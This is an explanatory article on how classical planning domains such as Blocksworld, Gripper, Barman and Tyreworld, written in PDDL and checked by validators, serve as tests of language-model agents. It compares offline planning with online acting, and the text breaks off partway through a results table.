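# Classical Planning Domains as Tests of Language-Model Agents on Long Tasks: Blocksworld, Gripper, Barman and Tyreworld

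## What classical planning is and why agents are tested on it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. Much of the work uses small artificial worlds with few rules. In Blocksworld a robot hand restacks blocks, and in Gripper a robot carries balls between rooms. Barman involves mixing drinks, and Tyreworld involves changing a flat tyre. Planning researchers have long used such worlds to compare search programs. Since 2022 researchers have also used them to test language models and, more recently, language-model agents, which choose their actions one at a time. The tasks can require long sequences of interdependent actions, and a computer can check the result. How much the result reveals about an agent's reasoning is harder to judge and depends on how these worlds work.

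### A task with two blocks

Suppose there is a table, two blocks called A and B, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. At the start, A is on B, B is on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have B on A.

A *state* is the full set of facts that hold at one moment. The starting state has four facts: A is on B, B is on the table, A is clear, and the hand is empty. A block is clear when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. An *action* changes one state into another. It has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the hand can carry it out, and *effects*, the facts that it makes true or false. Taking A off B has three preconditions: A is on B, A is clear, and the hand is empty. Its effects are that the hand holds A, B becomes clear, and all three preconditions become false.

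The hand cannot start with B, because A is on top of it. It has to take A off B, put A on the table, pick up B and stack B on A. Those four actions, in that order, are a *plan*. The general rules about blocks and hands are the *planning domain*. A *planning task* consists of the particular blocks, starting state and goal, and one domain can have any number of tasks. The goal here is a single fact, but in larger tasks it is usually a list of facts, each called a *goal condition*.

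Researchers write all this down in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file holds the rules. The action of taking one block off another looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

A second file holds the task:

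```
(:objects a b)
(:init (on a b) (ontable b) (clear a) (handempty))
(:goal (on b a))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders, so one definition covers every pair of blocks. The file lists only the facts that are true at the start. Any fact it leaves out is false by definition, as Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, γ the transition function, s₀ the starting state and G the set of goal states. The function γ(s, a) gives the state that follows when action a happens in state s, and is undefined if the preconditions of a do not hold in s. A sequence a₁, …, a_T is an *executable plan* if every action a_t is possible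 in state s_{t−1}, where s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t). An executable plan is a *valid plan* if its last state s_T is also in G. In the two-block example, "pick up B, stack B on A" is not executable because the first action fails. "Take A off B, put A on the table" is executable but not valid because it does not reach the goal.

Planning is called "classical" when it makes certain simplifying assumptions. *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on method in planning research, lists them: the planner knows the starting state, each action has one certain outcome, the whole state is visible, actions take no time, and the goal concerns only the final state. Classical planning also assumes that no other agent changes the state. Dropping an assumption leads to a different branch of the field. If the hand in Blocksworld sometimes drops a block, the problem belongs to probabilistic planning,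 and if actions take time, it belongs to temporal planning. When all the assumptions hold, a plan worked out beforehand will run exactly as computed.

### Validators, planners and agents

A *validator* is a program that checks a plan against the PDDL rules. It starts from the initial facts and checks each action's preconditions in turn. If one is missing, it stops. Otherwise it removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those that it makes true. It then compares the final state with the goal. The standard validator is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). Its developers built it for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand of the competitors' plans. It also suggests how to repair flawed plans.

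Checking whether a plan works takes polynomial time, whereas proving that no shorter plan exists is, in general, PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient algorithm for it is known. A test can therefore show conclusively whether an agent's plan works, but may not be able to show whether it is the shortest.

A *classical planner* is a search program that takes the PDDL files as input and finds a plan without a language model. For the two blocks, the search is trivial because the world has only five reachable states, which form a line: A on B, A in the hand, both blocks on the table, B in the hand, B on A. Getting from the first state to the last takes four actions, so the *optimal plan length* is four. But ten blocks can be arranged on a table in almost 59 million ways, and listing every arrangement soon becomes impractical as more blocks are added.

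Planners get round this with a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and explore the most promising states first. One classic method is to assume that actions never make anything false. In the two-block task, the hand would then still count as empty after taking A off B, so it could pick up B at once and stack it on A. This gives an estimate of three actions instead of the true four, but it is quick to compute and helps guide the search. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) presents a planner that instead estimates distance by working out which parts of a task depend on which. In a parcel-delivery task, for instance, moving a parcel depends on where the vans are, but moving a van doesn't depend on any parcel, so the planner can work out the parcels' routes first and the driving afterwards.

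Most established planners come with guarantees. A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists. Some search methods also guarantee a shortest plan. A language model, a program trained to continue text, offers none of these guarantees, so anyone who wants to trust its plans has to check them with a validator.

A *language-model agent* is a language model in a loop. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle in which the model reads a text description of the world, writes an action, and gets back a report of what changed or went wrong. In the two-block task, it might write "unstack A from B", read that the hand now holds A, and then choose its next action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems of this sort, which excludes a model that reasons at length and then prints a complete plan without interacting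 with the environment.

### Why these worlds make useful tests

When a language model plans something like a wedding, someone has to decide whether the plan is good. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, observe that human readers often give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt even when nobody could carry it out. Some research groups use a second language model to judge plans, which Katz and colleagues consider unreliable for planning problems. In Blocksworld, a validator can check the plan instead. It gives the same result every time and identifies the exact action at which a plan fails. It also catches illegal moves in runs that end in the correct state, which a check of the final state alone would miss.

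Researchers can also adjust the difficulty by changing the number of blocks, balls or drinks, while keeping the rules of the domain the same. Valmeekam and colleagues used three to five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used up to 477, with plans of more than a thousand actions. It would be hard to scale up errands on the web, for example, without changing the rules.

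Researchers can also generate new tasks, which matters because the well-known ones have been on the internet for years, often with their solutions, and a model may have seen them in training. Most competition domains come with a generator, a small program that produces random tasks of a chosen size. *PDDL Generators*, a collection by Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann, includes generators for Barman, Blocksworld and Gripper. But Katz and colleagues warn that a generator can produce two tasks that differ only in the names of the objects, and a model that has seen the solution to one has in effect seen the solution to the other.

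For small tasks, a planner can compute the shortest plan, which helps evaluators count an agent's wasted moves and decide how many actions to allow. This comparison is less exact for large tasks. For example, the longest Blocksworld plan that Corrêa and colleagues list, found by a planner called LAMA, has 1,194 actions, but a shorter plan for the same task may exist.

Valmeekam and colleagues split planning into two jobs. The first is discovering which actions are available and what they do. The second is choosing the right actions and ordering them so that none undoes what another needs. Language models have an obvious advantage in the first job because they are trained on a great deal of text about the world, and many everyday "plans", such as recipes, require little of the second. A PDDL domain specifies the available actions and their effects, so it tests only the second job.

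This holds only if the agent gets a correct description. Most agents read English, so somebody has to translate the PDDL. Katz and colleagues mention an early version of a benchmark in which a language model translated the action "get-pop", meaning to fetch a soda, as getting the population of an object. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also had a model write their descriptions, but checked them by hand against the original files.

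Household and web tests make it harder to tell whether an agent failed because it planned badly. One of AgentBoard's household tasks is to put a clean egg in the microwave. The agent does not know where the egg is and has to open the fridge to find it. One of its web tasks is to display certain issues in a software repository by clicking on numbered elements of a page. An agent that fails may instead have overlooked the egg, misread the page or not known that a sink is for washing things. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues criticize interactive benchmarks in general because failures can come from perception, a brittle interface or missing knowledge, and because the final checks do not establish that the earlier steps were permissible.

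Classical planning tests lack realism. Katz and colleagues consider the objection that planning with language models is a different problem, with shifting goals and partly described situations, and that strict validity is the wrong standard for it. They reply that such tasks are not planning until someone states them precisely enough to define a correct answer. That seems too strict as a rule about usefulness, since plenty of helpful advice has no validator, but it is sound for measurement. If a score mixes reading, searching, remembering and planning, a low value does not show which one failed.

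### From planning competitions to agent tests

PDDL dates from 1998, when its manual, *PDDL* (1998), introduced it as the language for a competition between planning programs at that year's AI planning conference. Planners had previously used a variety of input languages, which made them hard to compare. Five planners took part, and the domains included Gripper, according to *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998* (1998), the record kept by ICAPS, the field's main conference. In the first round of one track, 52 of the 140 problems were not solved by any planner. Many of the plans that the programs found had 30 or 40 steps, and some had more than 100. By comparison, the Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a benchmark commonly used for language models, need at most 16 steps.

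The organisers wanted to test planners on problems their developers had not seen, so each new competition needed new domains. Some domains also targeted known weaknesses in planners. Gripper is easy, but many of its situations differ only in which ball is where, and a program that searches forward can waste time on all of them. Barman and its relatives come from this tradition of designing problems that are hard for search programs, and there is no particular reason why the same features should be hard for a language model. Old tasks also became less useful as planners improved. Torralba, Seipp and Sievers, in *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning*, found some of them inadequate for evaluating current programs.

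In the competitions, a planner read the PDDL files and returned a finished plan. *PDDLGym* (Silver and Chitnis, 2020) instead gives the files to the environment, which uses them to run a simulation. The agent sees the current state, sends back an action, and receives the next state, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. By default, an impossible action leaves the state unchanged. Silver and Chitnis intended the software for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. Its 20 built-in domains included Blocksworld and Gripper, and they noted that many of the domains were relatively easy for modern planners.

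Tests of language models followed two years later. Valmeekam (2022) argued in *PlanBench* that the usual common-sense tasks could not show whether a model was planning or retrieving what it had read, and proposed using competition domains instead. In a 2023 follow-up, Valmeekam and colleagues made Blocksworld tasks with a competition generator and checked the answers with VAL. GPT-4, the best model they tried, solved about a third of the tasks. In both studies, models had to produce complete plans. In 2024, Ma and colleagues adapted PDDLGym to give its observations in words and added Gripper, Barman, Blocksworld and Tyreworld to AgentBoard, a suite of nine kinds of agent task that also includes online shopping and household chores.

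As these tests spread, researchers began to criticize how they were run. *ACPBench* (2024) starts from the premise that an agent can reach a goal without planning, and it includes questions about single steps, such as whether an action is possible in a given state. In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (2025), which became the 2026 position paper, Katz, Kokel and colleagues object that much recent work on language models repeats mistakes the planning field had already made and corrected. They ask researchers to keep the validator separate from the system under test, to generate new tasks, and to compare a method only with others that solve the same problem and offer the same guarantees. One of their examples is a checker built into the code for a particular puzzle, which may miss a model's use of actions outside the permitted set.

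Corrêa and colleagues followed this advice. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, checked every plan with VAL and ran competition-winning planners on the same tasks. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved slightly more tasks than any planner. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues extended this approach to agents. Their agents read the task in plain English, and a hidden PDDL model checks each action as they take it.

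## What Blocksworld, Gripper, Barman and Tyreworld ask of an agent

All four domains have short rules. Gripper has three kinds of action, Blocksworld four, Barman twelve and Tyreworld thirteen. But an agent can go wrong in each for a different reason.

### Blocksworld

Blocksworld dates from around 1970, when AI laboratories such as MIT's used toy blocks to study how a program could reason about simple physical changes. The usual PDDL version has the four actions from the two-block example. The agent uses *pickup* and *putdown* to lift a block from the table or place it there, and *unstack* and *stack* to lift a block from another block or place it on one.

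Ma and colleagues give their agents these rules in English, followed by a sample run. In the run printed in their appendix, the hand stacks b2 on b3, and the next observation wrongly lists b1 as being on b2, although b1 is still on the table. An agent could learn the wrong effect of stacking from this example.

The best-known Blocksworld task has only three blocks. Block C stands on A, and B is by itself on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Researchers call it the Sussman anomaly after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in the early 1970s in his work on a program that planned for one goal at a time. The shortest plan has six actions:

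1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

An agent that finishes one goal condition before turning to the other may have to undo its work. Suppose it first stacks B on C, which takes two actions because both blocks are clear. C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a three-block tower, and the agent has to take B off C again before it can free A.

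If the agent tries to put A on B first, it unstacks C, puts C down, picks up A and stacks it on B. It then has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. Whichever goal condition the agent completes first, it has to undo that work, and the full run takes ten actions instead of six.

The correct plan also puts B on C before it puts A on B, but it works because its first two actions free A to be put on B later. The agent has to start on one goal condition, complete the other and then return to the first. It also has to pass up a chance to satisfy a goal condition in two actions, so a score based on partial credit can favour the wrong start.

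Larger tasks contain the same kind of interference. *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes a 24-action plan for a task with twelve blocks. Eleven of the blocks have to move, and moving a block takes two actions, so the plan would have 22 actions if each block could go straight to its final place. But b5 starts above b10 and has to end up directly on top of it, and b10 has to move in between, so b5 has to move twice. In the plan, b5 goes onto b2 first and then, after eight other actions, to its final place. No valid plan can avoid the extra move, so 24 actions is the minimum.

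Not every Blocksworld task has this feature. Valmeekam and colleagues allowed for tasks in which the goal conditions hinder one another, help one another or do neither. Two sets of tasks with the same number of blocks can therefore differ in how much their goal conditions interfere.

### Gripper

In Gripper, which comes from the 1998 competition, a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. It can move between rooms, pick up a ball and drop a ball. With four balls, the shortest plan is to pick up two, move to the other room, drop both, go back and do the same with the other two. This plan takes eleven actions: four picks, four drops and three moves.

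With four balls, a robot that uses only one gripper needs seven moves instead of three, for a total of 15 actions. For any even number of balls *n*, the shortest plan has 3*n* − 1 actions, and the one-gripper plan has 4*n* − 1. The plans differ only in the number of moves, because each ball needs one pick and one drop either way. With 20 balls, the plans have 59 and 79 actions.

Both plans are valid, so an agent that leaves a gripper empty still succeeds unless it reaches the step limit. The agent mainly needs to use both grippers and repeat the same short routine while keeping track of which balls remain.

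Some tests use a version of Gripper with more rooms, where the agent has to make a real choice. *Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (Zhu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two robots, four rooms and six balls, two of which are already in the right place. One robot starts in room 3 with ball 1, which belongs in room 4, and ball 3, which belongs in room 1. Balls 5 and 6 are in room 4 and also belong in room 1.

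In the plan that Zhu and colleagues print, this robot performs every action. It picks up balls 1 and 3, goes to room 1 and drops ball 3. It then goes to room 4, drops ball 1, picks up balls 5 and 6, and takes them back to room 1, for a total of eleven actions. If it went to room 4 first, it would still be holding ball 3 after dropping ball 1, so it would have only one gripper free for the two balls there. It would need a second trip, which would bring the total to twelve actions. So a score on "Gripper" can mean different things depending on the version.

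### Barman

Barman first appeared in the 2011 planning competition. A robot with two hands makes two-ingredient cocktails using shot glasses, a shaker and a dispenser for each ingredient. It can pick up containers and put them down. It can fill, refill, empty and clean a glass, and pour from it into the shaker. It can also shake, empty and clean the shaker, and pour from it into a glass. Pouring into a clean shaker and pouring into one that already contains an ingredient are separate actions.

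If everything starts out clean, one cocktail takes ten actions:

1. Pick up a glass to measure with.
2. Fill it with the first ingredient.
3. Pour the ingredient into the clean shaker.
4. Clean the glass.
5. Fill it with the second ingredient.
6. Pour this into the shaker as well.
7. Put the glass down.
8. Pick up the shaker.
9. Shake it.
10. Pour the cocktail into another clean glass.

The only goal is to have the cocktail in the glass, which happens at the last step. Most of the work concerns facts that are not in the goal. After step 3, for instance, the measuring glass is empty but not clean, so the robot cannot fill it with a different ingredient. The robot also needs one hand to hold the shaker and the other free to shake it, so it puts the glass down in step 7. An agent that knows how to mix a drink but forgets one of these details will try an action that the rules do not allow.

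The next cocktail takes more work because the shaker still has some of the last one in it, so the robot has to empty and clean it first. Yu and colleagues print a plan of 36 actions for three cocktails. In this plan, before the robot puts down the measuring glass to shake the first cocktail, it refills the glass with an ingredient that the next cocktail also needs. This saves one action because a glass that last held the same ingredient doesn't need cleaning. It works only if the robot makes the cocktails in an order in which each shares an ingredient with the next.

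Ma and colleagues also suggest saving steps by using different containers to avoid repeated cleaning. This saves an action between cocktails, when the robot has to put the glass down anyway and can pick up a clean one next. It doesn't help in the middle of a cocktail, because swapping a dirty glass for a clean one takes two actions, putting one down and picking the other up, whereas cleaning takes one.

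### Tyreworld

The computer scientist Stuart Russell devised the original Tyreworld task, which is to replace one flat tyre. Later versions have several. At the start, the spare wheel and the tools are in the closed boot of a car. The agent has to fit and inflate the spare, put the flat wheel and all the tools in the boot, and close it. Yu and colleagues print a plan with 19 actions:

- **Preparing:** open the boot, then fetch the spare wheel, the wrench and the jack.
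- **Removing the flat wheel:** loosen the nuts, jack up the hub, undo the nuts, remove the wheel and put it in the boot.
- **Fitting the spare:** put it on, do up the nuts, lower the hub, put the jack away, tighten the nuts and put the wrench away.
- **Finishing:** fetch the pump, inflate the tyre, put the pump away and close the boot.

Much of this order is fixed. The agent has to loosen the nuts while the hub is on the ground and undo them after raising it. When fitting the spare, it has to do up the nuts before lowering the hub and tighten them afterwards. Other steps can happen at different points. In the printed plan, the agent inflates the tyre near the end, but it could fetch the pump at the start and inflate the tyre before fitting it. Unlike the robots in Gripper and Barman, it can carry any number of things.

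Yu and colleagues' prose description of Tyreworld does not match their PDDL. It includes random tyre failures and a journey to a destination, neither of which is in the PDDL. These features belong to a separate group of domains with similar names, including Triangle Tireworld, a probabilistic domain that Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues (2019) use in *ASNets* to study learned strategies. Readers comparing scores should check which domain each test used.

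The Tyreworld task has eight goal conditions, and five of them are true at the start: the boot is closed, the three tools are inside it and the nuts are tight. To change the wheel, the agent has to undo each of the five and later restore it. An agent that tries to protect the conditions already met cannot open the boot, because keeping it closed is one of them. In the printed plan, only one goal condition still holds by the time the agent has loosened the nuts.

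Each additional flat tyre adds 11 actions to the 19 needed for one, provided the agent keeps the tools out until it has finished. A task with ten flat tyres therefore takes 118 actions, most of which repeat the same routine with different wheels and nuts.

### How hard the domains are for a search program

Finding a valid plan in Blocksworld is easy. The agent can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. A block counts as correctly placed only if everything below it is also in its final position. This method moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move each one at least once, so the result is at most twice as long as the shortest plan.

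Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large task efficiently. The difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks, rather than from the kind of interference found in the Sussman anomaly. Suppose A stands on C and B stands on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. A and B are in each other's way, so one of them has to be moved to the table first. Here either choice works, but in a large task one block may be part of several deadlocks, and it is hard to resolve them all while setting aside as few blocks as possible. Gupta and Nau showed that a simple method finds a shortest plan whenever a task has no deadlocks.

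*Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) analyses 30 planning domains, including Blocksworld, Gripper and Tyreworld but not Barman. It studies general planners that estimate the distance to the goal by assuming that actions never make anything false. The proofs use an ideal version of this estimate, the length of the shortest plan under that assumption.

The four-ball Gripper task shows why this estimate can work well. Under the assumption, a gripper stays free after picking up a ball, and the robot counts as being in both rooms once it has moved. The starting estimate is nine actions: four picks, one move and four drops. Along the real eleven-action plan, the estimate runs 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It never rises and stays level for at most one action at a time.

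In the Sussman anomaly, however, the estimate starts at five and stays there after the right first action, taking C off A. Picking up B lowers it to four, so a program that always follows the lowest estimate will pick up B and stack it on C, where the estimate is still four. To get any further, it has to go back through a state with an estimate of five. Hoffmann calls such a trap a *local minimum* and proves that in Blocksworld there is no upper limit on how many actions a program may need to get out of one. For instance, to rebuild a tall tower on top of another block, the program has to take the whole tower apart while the estimate gets worse.

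Hoffmann proves that Gripper and Tyreworld have no local minima. They may still have level stretches, but the length of these stretches has a limit that does not depend on the size of the task. The table shows these limits beside the average length of the best plans that a classical planner found on 20 tasks per domain in *TWOSTEP* (Singh, Traum and Thomason, 2024). The planner had a time limit, so shorter plans may exist.

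| Domain | Average plan length (Singh and colleagues) | Most actions needed to reach a state from which the next action can improve the estimate (Hoffmann) |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 8.6 | 1 |
| Blocksworld | 17.7 | No limit |
| Barman | 64.9 | Not studied |
| Tyreworld | 121.4 | 6 |

These limits matter for the planner FF. From its current state, FF searches outwards until it finds a state with a better estimate, moves there and starts again. When a better state is always within a fixed distance, the total work grows only polynomially with the size of the task. This guarantee applies to the ideal estimate, which is NP-hard to compute, but FF uses an approximation. In practice, FF's results agree well with the theory. It does very well in Gripper and Tyreworld, and Blocksworld is among its most challenging domains.

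Small changes to the rules can alter this. Hoffmann also studies a version of Blocksworld that looks like the same puzzle to a person but has no hand, so one action moves a block directly from one place to another. In this version, plans are half as long, there are no local minima, and FF is much more efficient.

Zhu and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, to write complete plans for 20 tasks in each domain. It solved all the Tyreworld tasks, 90% of those in Gripper, 60% in Blocksworld and none in Barman. Newer models are far stronger, but the pattern is still informative because the model did best in the domain with the longest average plans in the table.

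Success in these domains does not require search. Toyer and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a planner on a few small tasks. The networks choose each action from the current state without looking ahead, and they can quickly solve much larger tasks in the same domain. A language-model agent might likewise follow a reliable rule, such as putting blocks on the table and building upwards, instead of comparing possible plans.

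### Which mistakes an agent can undo

In a test of foresight, it matters whether a bad action has lasting consequences. A *dead end* is a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. Blocksworld and Gripper have no dead ends, because every action has an inverse. Stacking reverses unstacking, putting down reverses picking up, and a robot that has moved to another room can move back.

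Inflating a tyre is the only action in Tyreworld that cannot be undone. Hoffmann shows that it never prevents an agent from reaching the goal, because no action or goal condition requires a tyre to be flat. The agent can reverse all its other actions, return to the starting situation with the tyre already inflated, and continue from there.

A wrong but permitted action in any of these three domains therefore leaves the agent at most one action further from the goal, so each such mistake adds at most two actions, including the wrong one. If the shortest plan has six actions, as in the Sussman anomaly, and the step limit is 20, an agent can make seven of these mistakes and still have time to finish. In AgentBoard, a forbidden action has no effect and uses only one step.

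An agent that acts one step at a time can therefore succeed in Blocksworld, Gripper and Tyreworld without foresight, by trying actions and repairing its mistakes. A run close to the optimal plan length would be stronger evidence of foresight, as would success under a step limit that leaves little room for repairs. Even then, a good fixed rule could produce the same actions.

Barman is different, at least under the 2011 competition rules, which let the robot empty the shaker only after it has shaken a finished cocktail. If the robot pours in two ingredients that do not belong to the same recipe, or the same ingredient twice, the shaker is full. The robot cannot shake the mixture, because no recipe matches, and it cannot empty the shaker, because it has not shaken anything. If the task has only one shaker and a cocktail still has to be made, the robot can never reach the goal.

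This trap depends on a single precondition. It disappears in versions of Barman where the robot can pour away unshaken ingredients, so evaluators need to check their own files. The trap is also fairly shallow, since the agent only has to check the recipe before pouring, not work out consequences many actions ahead.

Some other planning domains are more demanding in this respect because an agent cannot rely on repairing its mistakes. In Mystery, one of the domains Hoffmann studied, trucks deliver goods using fuel that they cannot replace. A route that looks sensible can use up fuel needed for a later delivery, and the agent may take many more permitted actions before the problem becomes apparent. The card game Freecell has similar dead ends. Success in such domains is therefore better evidence that the agent looked ahead.

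## Writing a whole plan and acting one step at a time

A researcher can give the same PDDL task to a language model in two ways. In *offline planning*, the model reads the rules, the starting state and the goal, and writes a complete plan before any action is carried out. In *online acting*, it chooses one action, receives an observation and then chooses the next.

In the Sussman anomaly, the three-block task in which C starts on A, an offline planner has to write all six actions in one go. After it writes "unstack C from A", it gets no feedback showing that the hand now holds C. If its next line is "pick up B", the plan isn't executable, and the answer fails even if every other line is right.

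An online agent can read that the hand holds C, and in some environments it can try again after a forbidden action. But it can also commit too early, for example by stacking B on C before freeing A.

Offline planning tests whether a model can work out the consequences of a long series of actions without help. Online acting also tests how the model uses feedback, so the result depends on what information the environment provides and how it handles the model's mistakes.

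### AgentBoard's planning environment

AgentBoard tests only online acting. It has 60 planning tasks, 10 to 20 for each of the four domains, averaging six goal conditions per task. Ma and colleagues adapted PDDLGym by writing rules that translate between its formal expressions and English. The fact `ontable(shaker1)` becomes "Shaker1 is on the table", and to clean a shaker the agent types "clean-shaker shaker1 with hand1 while hand2 is empty". The English command gives the agent a small hint by including a precondition that the formal command leaves out.

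The prompt has five parts: a line telling the model that it is a master in planning, the rules of the domain, one worked example, the goal, and the history of actions and observations. The model replies with one action. If the action's preconditions hold, PDDLGym carries it out and the model reads a description of the new state. Otherwise, the state stays the same, and the model reads that the action is not valid and that it should remember the restrictions.

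This message doesn't name the missing precondition. Ma and colleagues graded the feedback in their nine kinds of task on a three-point scale and put the planning tasks in the least informative class. But the agent can also type "check valid actions" to get a list of every action it can take at that moment. An agent that uses the list only has to work out which of the possible actions is useful.

The worked example for Blocksworld is a poor introduction to this command. In the printed version, the agent tries to pick up b2, gets the error message and asks for the list. The list includes picking up b2, which the environment has just rejected, and omits picking up b1, which works on the next turn. If the models received the example in this form, it gave them little reason to trust the list.

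In the planning tasks, the agent can see essentially everything relevant. Ma and colleagues describe their suite as mainly *partially observable*, meaning that the agent cannot see everything relevant and has to explore, but this applies to the household tasks. Apart from the slips in the example, the Blocksworld observations list where each block is, which blocks are clear and what the hand holds. Ma and colleagues also rate the planning tasks as needing no knowledge beyond the instructions. An agent that fails a planning task may have misread the text, but it has not overlooked a hidden object.

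A long run can produce more text than a model can take in at once. AgentBoard handles this with a *sliding window*, which drops the oldest part of the history. This should do little harm in a fully visible world, where the latest observation contains the whole state, but the agent loses its record of what it tried earlier.

Ma and colleagues compared the sliding window with two alternatives on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which could take in only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They measured progress rate, the largest share of goal conditions met at once during a run. On the planning tasks, the model averaged 25.0% with the sliding window, 19.1% when it summarized its own history, and 18.1% when the run stopped as soon as the text no longer fit.

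### Does it help to write down thoughts?

By default, agents in AgentBoard write only actions. A popular alternative is ReAct, in which the model writes a short thought before each action. When Ma and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, its progress rate on the planning tasks fell from 25.0% to 17.1%, and its success rate from 5.0% to 3.3%, a difference of one task out of 60.

They hypothesize that the thoughts used up limited room in the prompt over runs of up to 30 turns. That would fit the results of the memory comparison, but they did not test it separately. On tasks such as editing spreadsheets, though, the thoughts raised the same model's progress rate from 37.2% to 54.8%.

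In *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of writing thoughts from the effect of acting step by step. Their benchmark, AutoPlanBench, has four modes, in which the model writes either a whole plan or one action at a time, with or without thoughts.

They tested these modes on small tasks from 13 domains. Acting with thoughts outperformed a simple exhaustive search in seven domains and a planner that guarantees shortest plans in six. A planner without that guarantee is a fairer comparison, and it beat the language models throughout. So the drop that Ma and colleagues found applies to one early model with little room for text, and it doesn't show that thinking in words hinders planning.

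AutoPlanBench also automates the translation into English. A language model turns each fact and action into a short phrase with gaps for the objects, such as "{?obj} is at {?loc}", and fixed rules then assemble the phrases into a full description. A phrase may be clumsy or misleading, but the rules ensure that no precondition or effect is lost. Ma and colleagues wrote new translation rules for each domain. AutoPlanBench avoids this work, which makes it practical to turn many domains into tests.

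### The same tasks in both forms

The October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compares offline planning with online acting. It uses 50 tasks, ten in each of five domains. Three of the domains are Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and aeroplane. The other two are new. In LoadBalancing, the agent assigns traffic to computer servers, and in Hospital, it assigns patients to beds. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks range from 2 to 63 actions.

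The experiments tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The offline tests used six prompting methods with each model. The simplest, direct prompting, just asks for the plan. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step first, and Plan-and-Solve asks for a rough sketch of subgoals. The other three have the model list the constraints, revise its own draft, or compare several partial plans (Tree of Thoughts).

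In the online setting, each model ran with three agent designs: ReAct, Reflexion and Critic. Reflexion adds a memory of lessons from badly formed commands, and Critic adds a second call to the same model, which approves or rejects each action before it is carried out. Each model ran once on each of the 50 tasks with each of the nine methods, for a total of 1,800 runs.

The online environment is much stricter than AgentBoard. The agent starts with a general instruction and has to use tools to look up the goal, the objects, the rules and the current state. After each action, it learns only that the action happened and has to ask to see the new state. An action whose preconditions do not hold ends the run immediately. In one printed example, this happens when an agent tries to switch off a server that is still handling traffic. But if a command names an object that does not exist, the environment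 rejects it and the run continues.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues justify the strict rule on safety grounds, because outside a simulation such an action could be dangerous, illegal or physically impossible. The instruction warns the agents about the rule and advises them to check the state when unsure. Each tool use counts towards a limit that the agents do not know. For solvable tasks, the limit is three times the length of the shortest plan or 20, whichever is higher.

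### Why acting need never do worse

It may seem unfair to compare a planner that can write anything with an agent that one mistake can stop. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues answer this with a short proof. Take any offline planner P. An online agent can copy it as follows:

1. Use four tools to get the task overview, the objects, the action rules and the current state. Together these determine the task, and so the description that P would have read.
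2. Run P privately on that description, with the same random choices, and keep the plan it writes.
3. Carry out the plan one action at a time without looking at anything else.
4. Announce that the goal has been reached.

Because each action has one certain outcome and both tests use the same rules, the agent passes through exactly the states that a validator would compute for P's plan. If the plan is valid, the agent succeeds with the same number of actions. If P correctly reports that no plan exists, so does the agent. If P's answer is wrong, P scores zero, so the agent cannot score lower.

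The only condition is that the run fits within the call limit. A plan with |π| actions takes 4 + |π| + 1 calls, so the agent needs 4 + |π| + 1 ≤ K, where K is the limit. A six-action Blocksworld plan takes 11 calls, and the limit for that task is 20. An agent could run out of calls online while following a valid offline plan with far more actions than necessary, but every successful offline plan in the study would have fit within the limit.

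The proof shows that a safe strategy is available to every agent in the environment, but not that a language model will adopt it when asked to act. Agents in this study received an instruction to propose one action at a time, with no suggestion to write a full plan first.

The wording of the tasks also differed between the two tests. In the offline description of one LoadBalancing task, all traffic must be on a particular server, while in the online overview it should be on one server "if possible". The two goals are equivalent once the agent has worked out the constraints, but the online version takes more interpretation. Part of an agent's shortfall could come from such differences in wording rather than from weak planning.

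### Results of the comparison

All four models did worse online. The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved. No other agent design beat ReAct for any model.

| Model | Offline, direct prompting | Offline, best prompting method | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
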